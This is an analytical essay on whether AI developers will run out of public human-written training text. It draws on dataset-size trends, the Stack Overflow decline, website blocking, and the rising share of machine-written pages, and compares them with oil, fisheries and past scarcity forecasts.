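Epoch AI's table of training datasets is the best source for models up to August 2025. It shows language models' datasets growing 3.7-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold in Villalobos and colleagues' smaller sample. The figures for 2026 come from developers' own reports. DeepSeek says it trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a collection of 25 trillion. *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describe smaller collections.

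The last column below starts from Llama 3 and multiplies by 2.4 each year.

| Model | Date | Training data (trillion tokens) | On the 2.4-fold trend (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | 22 |
| Llama 4 (includes images and video) | April 2025 | 30 | 36 |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | 36 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 45 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 48 |
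| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 25 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | more than 32 | 86 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 116 |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | about 8 | 116 |

The trend held until Qwen3 and then stopped, at least among these models. DeepSeek-V4's dataset, a year later, was no larger than Qwen3's, but it would have been more than twice as large if the trend had continued. The use of human text may be growing even more slowly, since some datasets now include trillions of synthetic tokens.

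One entry in Epoch AI's table would reverse this conclusion. It lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. That figure looks like an estimate based on compute, not an OpenAI disclosure. The same table lists 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

The slowdown is well documented only for developers who publish their dataset sizes. The companies with the most compute are likely to reach the limit first, but they mostly keep their dataset sizes secret, so it isn't known whether the slowdown extends to them. This is the bigger gap in the evidence. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If all of that had gone into pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. If compute grew fivefold a year, a similar run would need all 300 trillion tokens about two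 and a half years after Grok 4, or around the start of 2028.

A stall in dataset size doesn't by itself show a shortage of good text, and pretraining has kept improving despite the stall. OpenAI released measurements of how well its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, predict computer code they had not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses these measurements and concludes that the gains are continuing. The measurements cover only code and don't show how much text OpenAI used.

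Better methods can also reduce the amount of text a developer needs to reach a given ability. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, or roughly half of what GPT-3 took. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs less than a trillion tokens. But Magic then trained with ten times as much compute and got a better model, and it plans to go further. Efficiency lowers the demand for text only if developers settle for the same ability, and so far they haven't.

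### Smaller models on more text

Developers can also change when they run out of text by changing the balance between model size and training data. Overtraining a model fivefold means using five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. For a fixed amount of training compute, that takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text and a model 2.2 times smaller. The smaller model takes less compute to run but performs slightly worse.

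In Epoch AI's simple model of developers' costs and revenues, overtraining by as much as a hundredfold might maximise profit, depending on how much demand rises with an AI model's quality. Fivefold overtraining would bring the limit forward by about a year, to 2027. Hundredfold overtraining uses ten times as much text, so it would cancel out a tenfold increase in the stock. Epoch AI projected that developers overtraining this much would have used up the stock by 2025. No developer has disclosed overtraining close to a hundredfold.

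The degree of overtraining is hard to define for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. Its 32 trillion training tokens come to 20 per total parameter, which is the Chinchilla ratio, but about 650 per active parameter, which would be more than thirtyfold overtraining.

### Larger models on the same text

Undertraining is the opposite choice: enlarging the model while keeping the dataset the same. Epoch AI estimates that this could provide the equivalent of up to about a hundred times more compute-optimal training before progress levels off.

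A rough calculation gives the same figure. If both exponents in the loss formula are 0.3, compute-optimal training makes the terms for too few parameters and too little text equal. An infinitely large model would remove the first term and so halve the avoidable loss. Under compute-optimal scaling, that loss is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is now compute, so halving it takes about 100 times the compute.

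Most of the benefit of adding parameters alone comes early. On the same assumptions, using ten times the compute this way is equivalent to about a sevenfold increase split in the best proportions between parameters and data. A hundredfold increase is equivalent to 23-fold, and a ten-thousandfold increase to only 68-fold. If compute grew fivefold a year, a developer who reached the data limit would get the benefit of about a fourfold increase after one year, and of about a 12-fold increase, rather than 25-fold, after two. Scaling starts to become less efficient at the forecast date, but a developer might not notice much at first.

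DeepSeek's two V4 models give some evidence that a larger model helps when the amount of text is fixed. DeepSeek trained both on more than 32 trillion tokens, but one has over five times as many parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger model does much better on tests of knowledge and attributes this to its greater capacity to retain what it learns in pretraining. The larger model also costs more to run. The rough calculation leaves out overfitting, so real gains from undertraining would probably fall short of a hundredfold.

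## Renewal and access: new text, blocked text and machine-written text

Hubbert could treat the supply of oil as fixed because the earth takes millions of years to make more. People write new text every day, so text may be more like a fishery than an oil field. People can fish indefinitely if they leave enough fish to breed. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. Even the low estimate is 12 times the number of tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.

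Most of this text is probably private. Messages on Meta's apps come to an estimated 165 trillion tokens a year, nearly the low end of the range, while posts on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter add only about 12 trillion.

The public web grows much more slowly. Google's index has stayed about the same size for a decade, even though people keep publishing pages. One explanation is link rot. Between 2% and 16% of links stop working each year, so new pages may do little more than replace lost ones, which would mean that websites add pages at around 10% a year. But the number of internet users grows by only 2 to 4% a year, and on Twitter, at least, each user posts about as much as before. Because the evidence conflicts, Villalobos and colleagues assume growth of anywhere from 0 to 10% a year.

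At the top of that range, the web gains about 51 trillion raw tokens a year. If a fifth of them are good enough for training, the web adds about 10 trillion usable tokens a year, or two thirds of Llama 3's dataset.

### How much time new writing buys

New writing changes the earlier formula for when a single training run would need the whole stock. If the stock grows by a fraction h each year, then

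T = ln(S/D)/ln(g/(1 + h))

where S is the effective stock, D is the largest dataset at the start and g is its yearly growth factor, as before. The table again starts from a stock of 300 trillion tokens and a dataset of 10 trillion.

| Growth in datasets per year | Years with a fixed stock | Years if the stock grows 10% a year | Gain (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140% | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 13 | 20 | 7 |
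| 15% | 24 | 77 | 52 |

If datasets kept growing at the rate developers maintained until 2024, all the new writing in the world would delay the limit by about six months. At 15% growth a year, it would delay the limit by half a century, and at less than 10%, datasets would never catch up with the web. The lower growth rates in the table are plausible, because the datasets that developers disclose have stopped growing since Qwen3. But a developer in that position would have only a small amount of new text to add each year, and could not go back to multiplying its text every year.

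### Fish and writers

Fishery biologists often describe a stock of fish with the logistic equation, the same one that Hubbert fitted to oil:

yearly growth = rB(1 − B/K)

B is the weight of fish in the sea, K is the most the water can support, and r is the growth rate when fish are few. In Hubbert's equation, the running total was the oil that producers had already extracted. Here, B is the fish still alive, so the catch a fleet can sustain depends on how many fish it leaves behind.

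Suppose K is a million tonnes and r is 0.4. A stock of 500,000 tonnes grows by 100,000 tonnes a year, and a fleet can catch that much every year without shrinking the stock. A stock of 200,000 tonnes grows by only 64,000. If the fleet still takes 100,000, the stock falls to 164,000 and its growth falls to about 55,000. The fishery will collapse if the fleet keeps catching that much.

Training removes nothing from the web, so text can't be overfished in this way. The people who write in public are the closest counterpart to the breeding fish, and training on their pages doesn't remove them either. Chatbots might reduce their number, if people who used to ask and answer questions on public websites now ask a model instead. That would be more like a dam keeping salmon from their spawning grounds than like overfishing, because the damage would come from people using models rather than from developers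 collecting text. It would continue even if developers stopped training on web pages.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions and answer each other's. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) counted weekly posts there from January 2022 to May 2023, which spans ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They compared the site with four others that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was poor at then, and two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had no official access to it. The estimated effect is the change on Stack Overflow minus the change on the other four, which removes changes common to all five.

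Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to the other sites. Weekly posts had already been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, but in those six months they fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier pace. Posts about widely used languages such as Python fell most. Models have the most training data for those languages, so this pattern fits the explanation that people were switching to ChatGPT.

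A weakness of the comparison is that anything that happened only to Stack Overflow, such as a change in how moderators treated newcomers, would count as an effect of ChatGPT. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tried to avoid this by comparing communities on a single site. They studied 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or advice, such as legal and technical help, and 90 hobby communities, such as knitting. For each group, they compared the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier.

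Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to those in the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT's release. They found apparent effects as large as the published ones, because different kinds of community were already growing and shrinking at different rates.

That is a fair objection to treating 25% as a precise estimate, but it is much harder to explain the later decline in the same way. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly counts of new questions from the site's public database: a record 207,169 in March 2014, 109,120 in November 2022, 17,915 in December 2024, 4,166 in December 2025 and 969 in September 2026. The number fell by about 7% a year from the 2014 peak to the release of ChatGPT, and has fallen by about 70% a year since. Many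 programmers blame the site's harsh tone and its habit of closing questions as duplicates. That may well explain the slow decline, but it is a poor explanation for a sudden tenfold increase in the rate.

The counts leave out deleted questions. Since older months have had more time to lose questions, the true fall is probably slightly steeper.

Basic questions declined first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to sort 54,600 sampled questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from 33% of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The decline in basic questions was concentrated in topics that programmers had already discussed at length, where a chatbot is most likely to give the right answer.

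If those shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200, and basic questions fell by 99%.

A fishery can collapse faster when the fleet takes the largest breeding fish, and the loss of expert contributors may be having a similar effect on online communities. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with the highest reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. In the first six months, however, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among novices and experts.

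The loss is tiny in tokens. Stack Overflow had about 58 million posts by mid-2023. If they average 200 tokens each, which is a guess, they total about 12 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Llama 3's dataset. The site matters because programmers used it to record how to fix problems with new software, often before anyone else had written the answer down. Models can learn some of this from documentation and code, but nobody knows how much.

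Other sites have changed less. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of Korean Wikipedia, reports that earlier research found only muted effects on Wikipedia editing. On GitHub, where programmers share code, *Coding Alone?* finds that people's output has become less closely linked to their reviews, comments and other public exchanges. Writing seems to fall most where people wrote mainly to get an answer that a chatbot can now give them, rather than for other reasons, such as sharing their knitting.

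Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community objects that predictions of the site's demise "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). The objection is right about the existing archive, which remains as useful as it was, but it doesn't cover questions that nobody has asked in public yet.

People still ask questions, but they ask a chatbot, and the exchange stays with the company that runs it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this gives the leading company a growing advantage, because it can learn from its users while its competitors lose a public source. Much of the missing text therefore exists, but other developers can't get it.

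### Oil shortages that began with politics

Oil importers have faced this problem too. The major sudden shortages of 1973, 1979 and 1990 began with the Arab oil embargo, the Iranian Revolution and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, rather than with depletion.

In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output and refused to sell oil to the United States, the Netherlands and some other countries that had supported Israel in that month's war. The cuts removed about 7% of world supply, and the price roughly quadrupled by early 1974. Depletion left the United States more exposed to the shortage but didn't cause it. American production had peaked in 1970, so American companies no longer had spare wells to open when imports fell.

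The war with Iran that began in late February 2026 caused a disruption of similar size. From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to IEA figures reported in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). That is a loss of 7 to 8%. Supply then rose by 5.3 million barrels a day in two months and reached 105.4 million in October, still 2.9 million less than a year earlier.

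The IEA's members responded to the shortage by pledging a record release from their emergency reserves. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) describes how some tankers switched off their tracking signals and crossed the Strait of Hormuz in the dark. Demand fell by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter. By October supply exceeded demand for the first time since the war began, though oil still cost about $96 a barrel in mid-November.

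Anyone who had forecast supply in 2026 from reserves alone would have missed all this. The Gulf's oil was still there.

### Websites that refuse

The owners of text can also withhold it. Most websites have a file called robots.txt, which asks crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away from some or all of the site. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, examined how these requests had changed on about 14,000 websites. It measured the effect partly on C4, a collection of web text that many developers have trained on. In a single year, websites holding about 5% of the text in C4 had asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away completely. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, the figure was 28%. Terms of service, which are legal documents separate from robots.txt, restricted crawling for 45% of the collection.

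The gap between 5% and 28% matters more than either number. The first websites to refuse were disproportionately news organisations, forums and others with regularly updated writing they could hope to sell. A count of blocked pages would therefore understate how much good new text developers were losing.

A request in robots.txt stops only crawlers that obey it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. It also started testing paid crawling. When a crawler asks for a page, Cloudflare replies with a price and a "payment required" code. If the operator agrees to pay, the crawler asks again, and Cloudflare delivers the page and passes the money to the website.

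Website owners have more and more reason to use such tools. In June 2026 Cloudflare reported that bots were generating more web traffic than people, as kaztaira (2026) notes in the Japanese blog post *「35％がAI製」ネット新規ページで米調査*. Owners pay to serve pages to bots, which don't look at advertisements.

Blocking is less harmful to developers than an oil embargo in one way and more harmful in another. Developers keep every page they collected before the website closed, like an emergency reserve that never runs down, although newcomers have no old copies and everyone loses access to what the website publishes next. But blocked text is harder to replace than embargoed oil, because a developer shut out of one newspaper's archive can't buy the same articles from another newspaper. The 1973 embargo on particular countries worked poorly because traders could send them oil from elsewhere, and the harm came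 from the cut in total output.

Some websites that restrict access to their data will license it to companies that pay. Reddit, for example, restricted its data and then licensed it to Google in February 2024.

### A shortage of Chinese text

Chinese developers may have the clearest data shortage caused by restricted access. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, compared with 49% for English and 5% for Japanese. Well over a billion people speak Chinese, and they write a great deal, but much of their writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share data with outside developers. Chinese publishers are also adding bans on AI training.

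Taken literally, 1.3% of the indexed web would be about 6.6 trillion raw tokens, or perhaps 1.3 trillion after filtering. That is probably too low, because estimates of each language's share of the web vary widely. Villalobos and colleagues cite figures for English that range from 20% to 59%, depending on the source and method, and the Chinese share is probably just as uncertain.

Despite the shortage, Chinese companies have built some of the largest datasets that any developer has disclosed. By this estimate, the datasets for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 are far larger than the Chinese-language web could supply. The companies can use text in other languages to teach a model grammar, reasoning and programming, but English text is a poorer source of knowledge about Chinese law, local medicine or everyday speech in Chengdu.

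In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, health care, finance and other fields. A government can order state bodies to open records that no buyer could obtain at any price. But the plan covers specialist fields, and would add much less general text than access to WeChat would. Most WeChat conversations are private, so users would have good reason to object to that access.

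### How much of the new web is machine-written

New pages written by a model are worth less to a developer who wants human writing. The Pew Research Center studied about 490,000 English pages that the archive Common Crawl had collected over five years. According to kaztaira, the program Open Pangram found strong signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing in 9.6% of a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%. *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (Constantin, 2026) gives the same results in round figures.

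The two percentages differ so much because most of the web is old. If nearly all the machine-written pages are recent, then only about 27% of the sample was published after ChatGPT's release, and the older pages lower the overall percentage. The 35% figure is the relevant one for renewal. At that rate, if the web grows by 10% a year, human writers may account for only about 6.5 percentage points of that growth.

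*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a higher share, with AI-generated or AI-edited text on about one in four crawlable pages in August 2026, and finds that the share is rising faster each year. Both studies used Open Pangram, so the difference probably comes more from which pages they sampled and how they weighted them than from the detector.

No detector is exact. Suppose it catches a fraction s of machine-written pages and wrongly flags a fraction f of human ones. If it flags a fraction q of all pages, the true machine-written share is

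p = (q − f)/(s − f)

If the detector flagged 10% of pages and caught 90% of the machine-written ones, the true share would be about 10% with a 1% rate of wrongly flagging human pages, but only 6% with a 5% rate. Pages from before 2022 are a good check because almost everything the detector flags there must be a mistake. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the uncorrected detector gave substantially higher shares for those years than the corrected model did, so the correction matters. The figure of one in four already includes this correction.

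Other detectors have done worse. Ibrahim and Zaki used Fast-DetectGPT on Reddit posts and found that it couldn't reliably tell machine-written comments from human ones. They left out texts under 200 characters as too short to judge, and cite evidence that detectors are biased against people writing English as a second language. They used the scores only to compare averages between groups, where constant errors cancel out.

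A developer has the harder job of deciding about each page. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 350 of 1,000 new pages are machine-written, filtering would leave 637 human pages and 35 machine-written ones, which is about 5% contamination, and would lose only 13 human pages. That is a good result if the detector stays that accurate as models change and the developer wants to remove all the machine-written pages. But many of those pages are a person's own report or argument tidied by a chatbot, and the information in them is still new.

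### Steel from sunken warships

Some people compare text written before ChatGPT to low-background steel, which was made before nuclear weapons tests began in 1945. The tests spread radioactive particles through the atmosphere, and because steelmaking uses large amounts of air or of oxygen taken from it, new steel became slightly radioactive. This did not matter for structures such as bridges, but it made the steel unsuitable for instruments that measure very faint radiation. Makers of these instruments looked for older steel, some of which came from German warships sunk in 1919 at Scapa Flow in Scotland. John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of Cloudflare, runs a website named after this steel that lists collections of text from before the spread of AI writing.

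The comparison holds for provenance. A date before November 2022 is better evidence than any detector's score that a person wrote a text. Developers can't retroactively collect pages they failed to save, so an old crawl of the web might become more valuable with time.

But ordinary new steel is now clean enough for most instruments, because the main nuclear powers stopped testing in the atmosphere after a treaty in 1963 and cobalt-60, one of the contaminants, loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years. Machine-written text doesn't decay, and its share of the web is still rising. Copying partly makes up for this, since every developer can use the same clean archive, while a piece of a warship can go into only one instrument.

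The comparison with contaminated steel is also imperfect because radioactivity is never useful to someone building a radiation detector, while machine-written text can help train a model if someone has checked or selected it. Developers who keep their human text can probably avoid model collapse.

The largest difference between steel and text is that steel from 1919 works as well as steel made today, while text from 2022 contains nothing about later events. To cover those events, developers need new human writing, which is easier to find in some parts of the web than others. In Pew's 2026 sample, the detector found signs of AI writing on 9.4% of pages at .com addresses, but on 1% of pages at American universities' .edu addresses and 0.8% of pages at .gov addresses.

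## What a record of failed forecasts can and cannot prove

Many people dismiss the forecasts about text without looking at web crawls, filters or synthetic data. They reason that experts have predicted shortages since the nineteenth century and have usually been wrong, so the latest forecasts are probably wrong too. Oil & Gas Journal described this thinking in 2005, writing that failed forecasts made with Hubbert's method had led to an "implicit belief that such predictions will always fail".

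A record of failed forecasts is a reasonable starting point, because someone who knows nothing else about a forecast should ask how often similar ones came true. But nobody has a full list of scarcity forecasts, and the ones people remember are not a fair sample.

### Which forecasts people remember

A forecast that the world will run out of oil in a certain year makes a good story once the year has passed. One that comes true becomes ordinary history, and people forget that anyone forecast it. Suppose people are m times as likely to remember a failure as a success, and a fraction q of the forecasts they remember came true. The real success rate is then

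p = mq/(1 − q + mq)

If one in ten remembered forecasts came true, but failures are three times as likely to be remembered as successes, the real success rate is 25%, not 10%. Nobody has measured how much more likely failures are to be remembered, so this calculation shows only how large the distortion could be.

Some of the famous failures also share a cause. American shale oil undermined both Deffeyes's date for the world peak and Campbell and Laherrère's expectations for total supply, so those two forecasts are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

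### Northern cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador are the standard example of a warning that came true. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, after trawlers with freezers and sonar arrived. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* cites later estimates that the weight of cod large enough to catch fell by 82% between 1962 and 1977. Canada then took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast and foreign boats left, but local crews replaced them. The number of fishers in Newfoundland rose from 15,000 in 1975 to 35,000 in 1980.

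By the late 1980s, inshore crews were catching less cod every year despite fishing harder. Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) reports that offshore trawlers still had good catches, but in a shrinking area further south, so their catches hid the decline. A report for an association of inshore fishers suggested that government scientists were overestimating the remaining cod by more than 100%, and an internal government review confirmed this in 1989. Scientists recommended halving the quota, but the government ignored them.

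By 1992 the cod spawning stock was at 1% of its estimated peak. The government banned cod fishing that year. The ban was supposed to last two years but lasted, with some exceptions, until 2024. Nearly 30,000 people in the province lost their jobs.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) attributes the cod's decline to extreme cold as well as overfishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, also collapsed in 1991. The assessment's model estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At that rate, only about 8% of cod aged five or more would survive a year even without fishing.

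The stock is now officially in the "healthy zone", and the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) sets the new quota at 59,000 tonnes, about 7% of the 1968 catch. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that it has lowered the thresholds for each zone, so the stock's status has improved more than the increase in fish alone would justify. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) criticizes the "healthy" label for the same reason.

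The share of exhaustion forecasts that have come true depends on which resources are counted. Few forecasts about minerals have come true, but including fisheries adds at least one correct forecast, of the disastrous collapse of cod. Unlike cod, text isn't depleted by use, and it doesn't clearly belong with either minerals or fisheries.

### The North Sea and 139 oil regions

Oil has had lasting declines too. British oil production fell from 137 million tonnes in 1999 to 31 million in 2025, according to the UK government's yearly energy statistics (*DUKES 2026 Chapter 3*, 2026). That is an average fall of about 5.6% a year, the same rate the IEA found for conventional fields past their peak.

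The offshore trade body mainly blames policy, not geology, for the decline in UK output (OEUK, *Business Outlook Report 2026*, 2026). This is partly fair for recent years, because a windfall tax introduced in 2022 has raised the total tax on profits from 40% to 78%. Journal of Petroleum Technology's *UK Continental Shelf* reports that output has since fallen by 190,000 barrels a day. But output fell by 2.27 million barrels a day between 1999 and 2024, so the tax could explain only about a twelfth of the decline even if it caused all the recent losses. The regulator expects no recovery and assumes that crude output will fall by 9% a year beyond its five-year forecast (NSTA, 2026).

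Few people cite the North Sea as a case of scarcity, probably because British drivers never noticed it. Refineries bought their oil elsewhere.

Brandt (2006), in *Testing Hubbert*, checked how common such declines are. Brandt collected production records for 139 regions, from American states to whole continents, and fitted each record with symmetrical and lopsided versions of three shapes: Hubbert's bell, a straight rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall. When scoring the fits, Brandt penalised the lopsided versions for their extra parameter, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits better.

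No single-peaked curve usefully fitted production in 16 regions, including Ohio, Illinois and Iraq. In 59 of the other 123, the symmetrical bell fitted best of the three symmetrical shapes. Production had been falling long enough in 74 regions to compare the two sides of the peak, and in 67 of these it had risen faster than it fell. The median rise was 7.8% a year and the median decline 2.6%. Once Brandt allowed lopsided curves, the symmetrical bell fitted best in only 5 of the 74.

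Hubbert's success was partly luck, because oil production in the United States had risen and fallen more evenly than in most countries. Brandt also found that the bell curve fitted large regions hardly better than small ones, which weakens the usual defence that the curve suits areas with many oil fields.

The 139 regions overlap, so they are not independent tests. Texas, for example, counts once by itself and again within the United States and North America. Brandt also tested how well curves fit past production, not how well they predicted future production. Still, the results show that long declines after a peak are common, which supports forecasting one but not using a bell curve to predict its date and shape. The declines can also be temporary, as Brandt warned two years before American production began to recover.

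### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

The best-known test of scarcity forecasts was a wager between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep raw materials cheap, while Ehrlich had predicted disaster in *The Population Bomb* (1968). Simon challenged Ehrlich to pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on 29 September 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if they cost less.

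All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and the basket lost about 58% of its value. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07. In a passage that Meadows quotes, Ehrlich told a reporter that "the bet doesn't mean anything" and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says as he passes the tenth floor that things are going well.

Ehrlich lost the bet partly through bad luck. In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) reran it with the same five metals for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008.

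| | Ten-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of periods | 99 | 84 |
| Share that Ehrlich would have won | 61.6% | 59.5% |
| Ehrlich's average return | 12.8% | 15.0% |

The decade Simon and Ehrlich bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. *Better lucky than good* (2022), which uses the methods of financial economics, similarly finds that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully built portfolio.

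However, these 99 periods overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 99 independent tests. A bet from 1950 to 1960 shares nine of its ten years with a bet from 1951 to 1961, and the whole record contains only ten full decades that don't overlap. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a bet on the entire century. The rerun also ends during a commodity boom, and its best decade for Ehrlich was the last, 1998 to 2008. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, extends the original bet to 2024 and finds only copper and chromium more expensive than in 1980, though the tungsten figures stop in 2019.

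Five metals are a narrow sample. *From Boom to Bust* (Jacks, 2013) follows 40 commodities, including crops, meat and fuels. A later revision puts the rise in their real prices at 34% between 1950 and 2015, with each commodity weighted by the value of its production in 1975. Crops mostly became cheaper, oil and gas became more expensive, and some metals rose in price while others fell. Jacks has since extended the data to 2023, which gives a rise of 41% since 1900, or 0.28% a year.

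Prices also swing above and below this trend for decades. When large countries industrialise, demand grows faster than the output of mines and wells, and then new supply brings prices down again. Jacks dates one such cycle from 1965 to 1996, so Simon won his bet during its second half.

Simon was closer to right on the larger question than on the details. Raw materials don't always get cheaper, but a price rise of 0.28% a year is nothing like the crisis Ehrlich expected. However, the reruns show that people read too much into the famous result, which covers only one basket of materials over one decade.

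### Jevons and British coal

It can be hard even to tell whether a forecast failed. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's prosperity depended on cheap coal and that coal would not stay cheap. British mines had produced 83.6 million tons in 1861, and output was growing by about 3.5% a year. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had more than 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface.

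At the 1861 rate of consumption, Britain's estimated coal reserves would have lasted a thousand years. If consumption grew 3.5% a year, Bartlett's formula gives 104 years. Jevons calculated that Britain would need 2.6 billion tons a year by 1961 and concluded that such growth was impossible.

He expected British coal to become more expensive as miners dug deeper, not to run out, and he thought industry would move to countries with better seams, above all the United States. In his view, more efficient steam engines would not help, because cheaper power would lead people to use more of it. He expected growth to slow noticeably within a century.

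British output peaked in 1913, 48 years after the book, at 287 million tons. It had grown by about 2.4% a year since 1861, and American output had already overtaken it. Jevons was right about all of that, but Britain still had plenty of coal. Mining at the 1913 rate every year from 1861 to 2024 would have extracted about 47 billion tons, little more than half of Hull's estimate. Export customers found other suppliers, ships changed to oil, and North Sea gas later heated British homes. Gas, nuclear power and wind replaced coal in power stations, and the last coal-fired station closed in September 2024. Jevons had considered petroleum and dismissed it as scarcer than coal.

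Jevons's warning about coal did lead to action. William Gladstone, then chancellor of the exchequer, used it in 1866 to argue for paying off some of the national debt, and a royal commission spent years estimating how much coal the country had. Neither did much to replace coal. Crookes's warning about nitrogen is a better example of a forecast that directed people towards a remedy, though Haber and BASF also had commercial reasons to look for one.

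A simple tally of outcomes treats such warnings unfairly. Suppose a danger would become real with probability d if nobody acted, and that a warning leads to a successful remedy with probability a. The share of warnings that come true is then

d(1 − a)

If a danger has an 80% chance of occurring without action, and action has a 75% chance of averting it, only 20% of such warnings come true. A forecaster who judged the danger correctly would therefore look unreliable. By contrast, scientists' warnings about cod came true because the Canadian government ignored them.

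This defence is easy to abuse, because any failed forecaster can say that people listened. It needs evidence that the remedy worked and that the warning helped bring the remedy about. For example, many forecasts were never tested because growth in oil demand slowed, but the 1973 embargo and high prices did more to slow it than any book's warning.

Epoch AI built this kind of response into its forecast about text. It notes that AI companies spend far more on computing power than on data, and expects the reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. It expects developers to succeed with synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training because so much money would go into them. Developers may then leave some public text unused, in which case the predicted date for running out would be wrong for a reason Epoch AI gave in advance.

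### An honest condition and an escape

Forecasters can also protect a claim by narrowing it. When total oil production kept rising, peak-oil authors pointed out that they had meant conventional oil. In the Oil & Gas Journal article *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, Michael Lynch accused them of modifying the theory to fit reality until little remained except the truism that companies have to find oil before they can produce it.

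Brandt is kinder and, on this point, more accurate. Campbell had been clear about what he was forecasting. The two camps argued as if their estimates were comparable, but one cared about a particular kind of oil and the other about whatever replaced it.

The fairest test seems to be whether a forecaster stated the forecast's condition before the result was known and drew no conclusion that went beyond it. Campbell and Laherrère stated their condition in advance, in 1998, but did less well at keeping their conclusion within it, because the trouble they warned of depended on a shortage of oil in general.

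Epoch AI's forecast covers only public text written by people. In 2024, Epoch AI cited legal and practical obstacles to using private text, and argued that images and video are easier to produce in quantity and that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI was open about this limit, so it would be unfair to call the forecast wrong because a developer trained on video.

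The phrase "if trends continue" is weaker because nobody has said how far growth in computing power would have to slow before the condition fails. A forecaster could therefore use it to excuse almost any result. The published probabilities also allow for some slowing, so a modest slowdown shouldn't count as an excuse.

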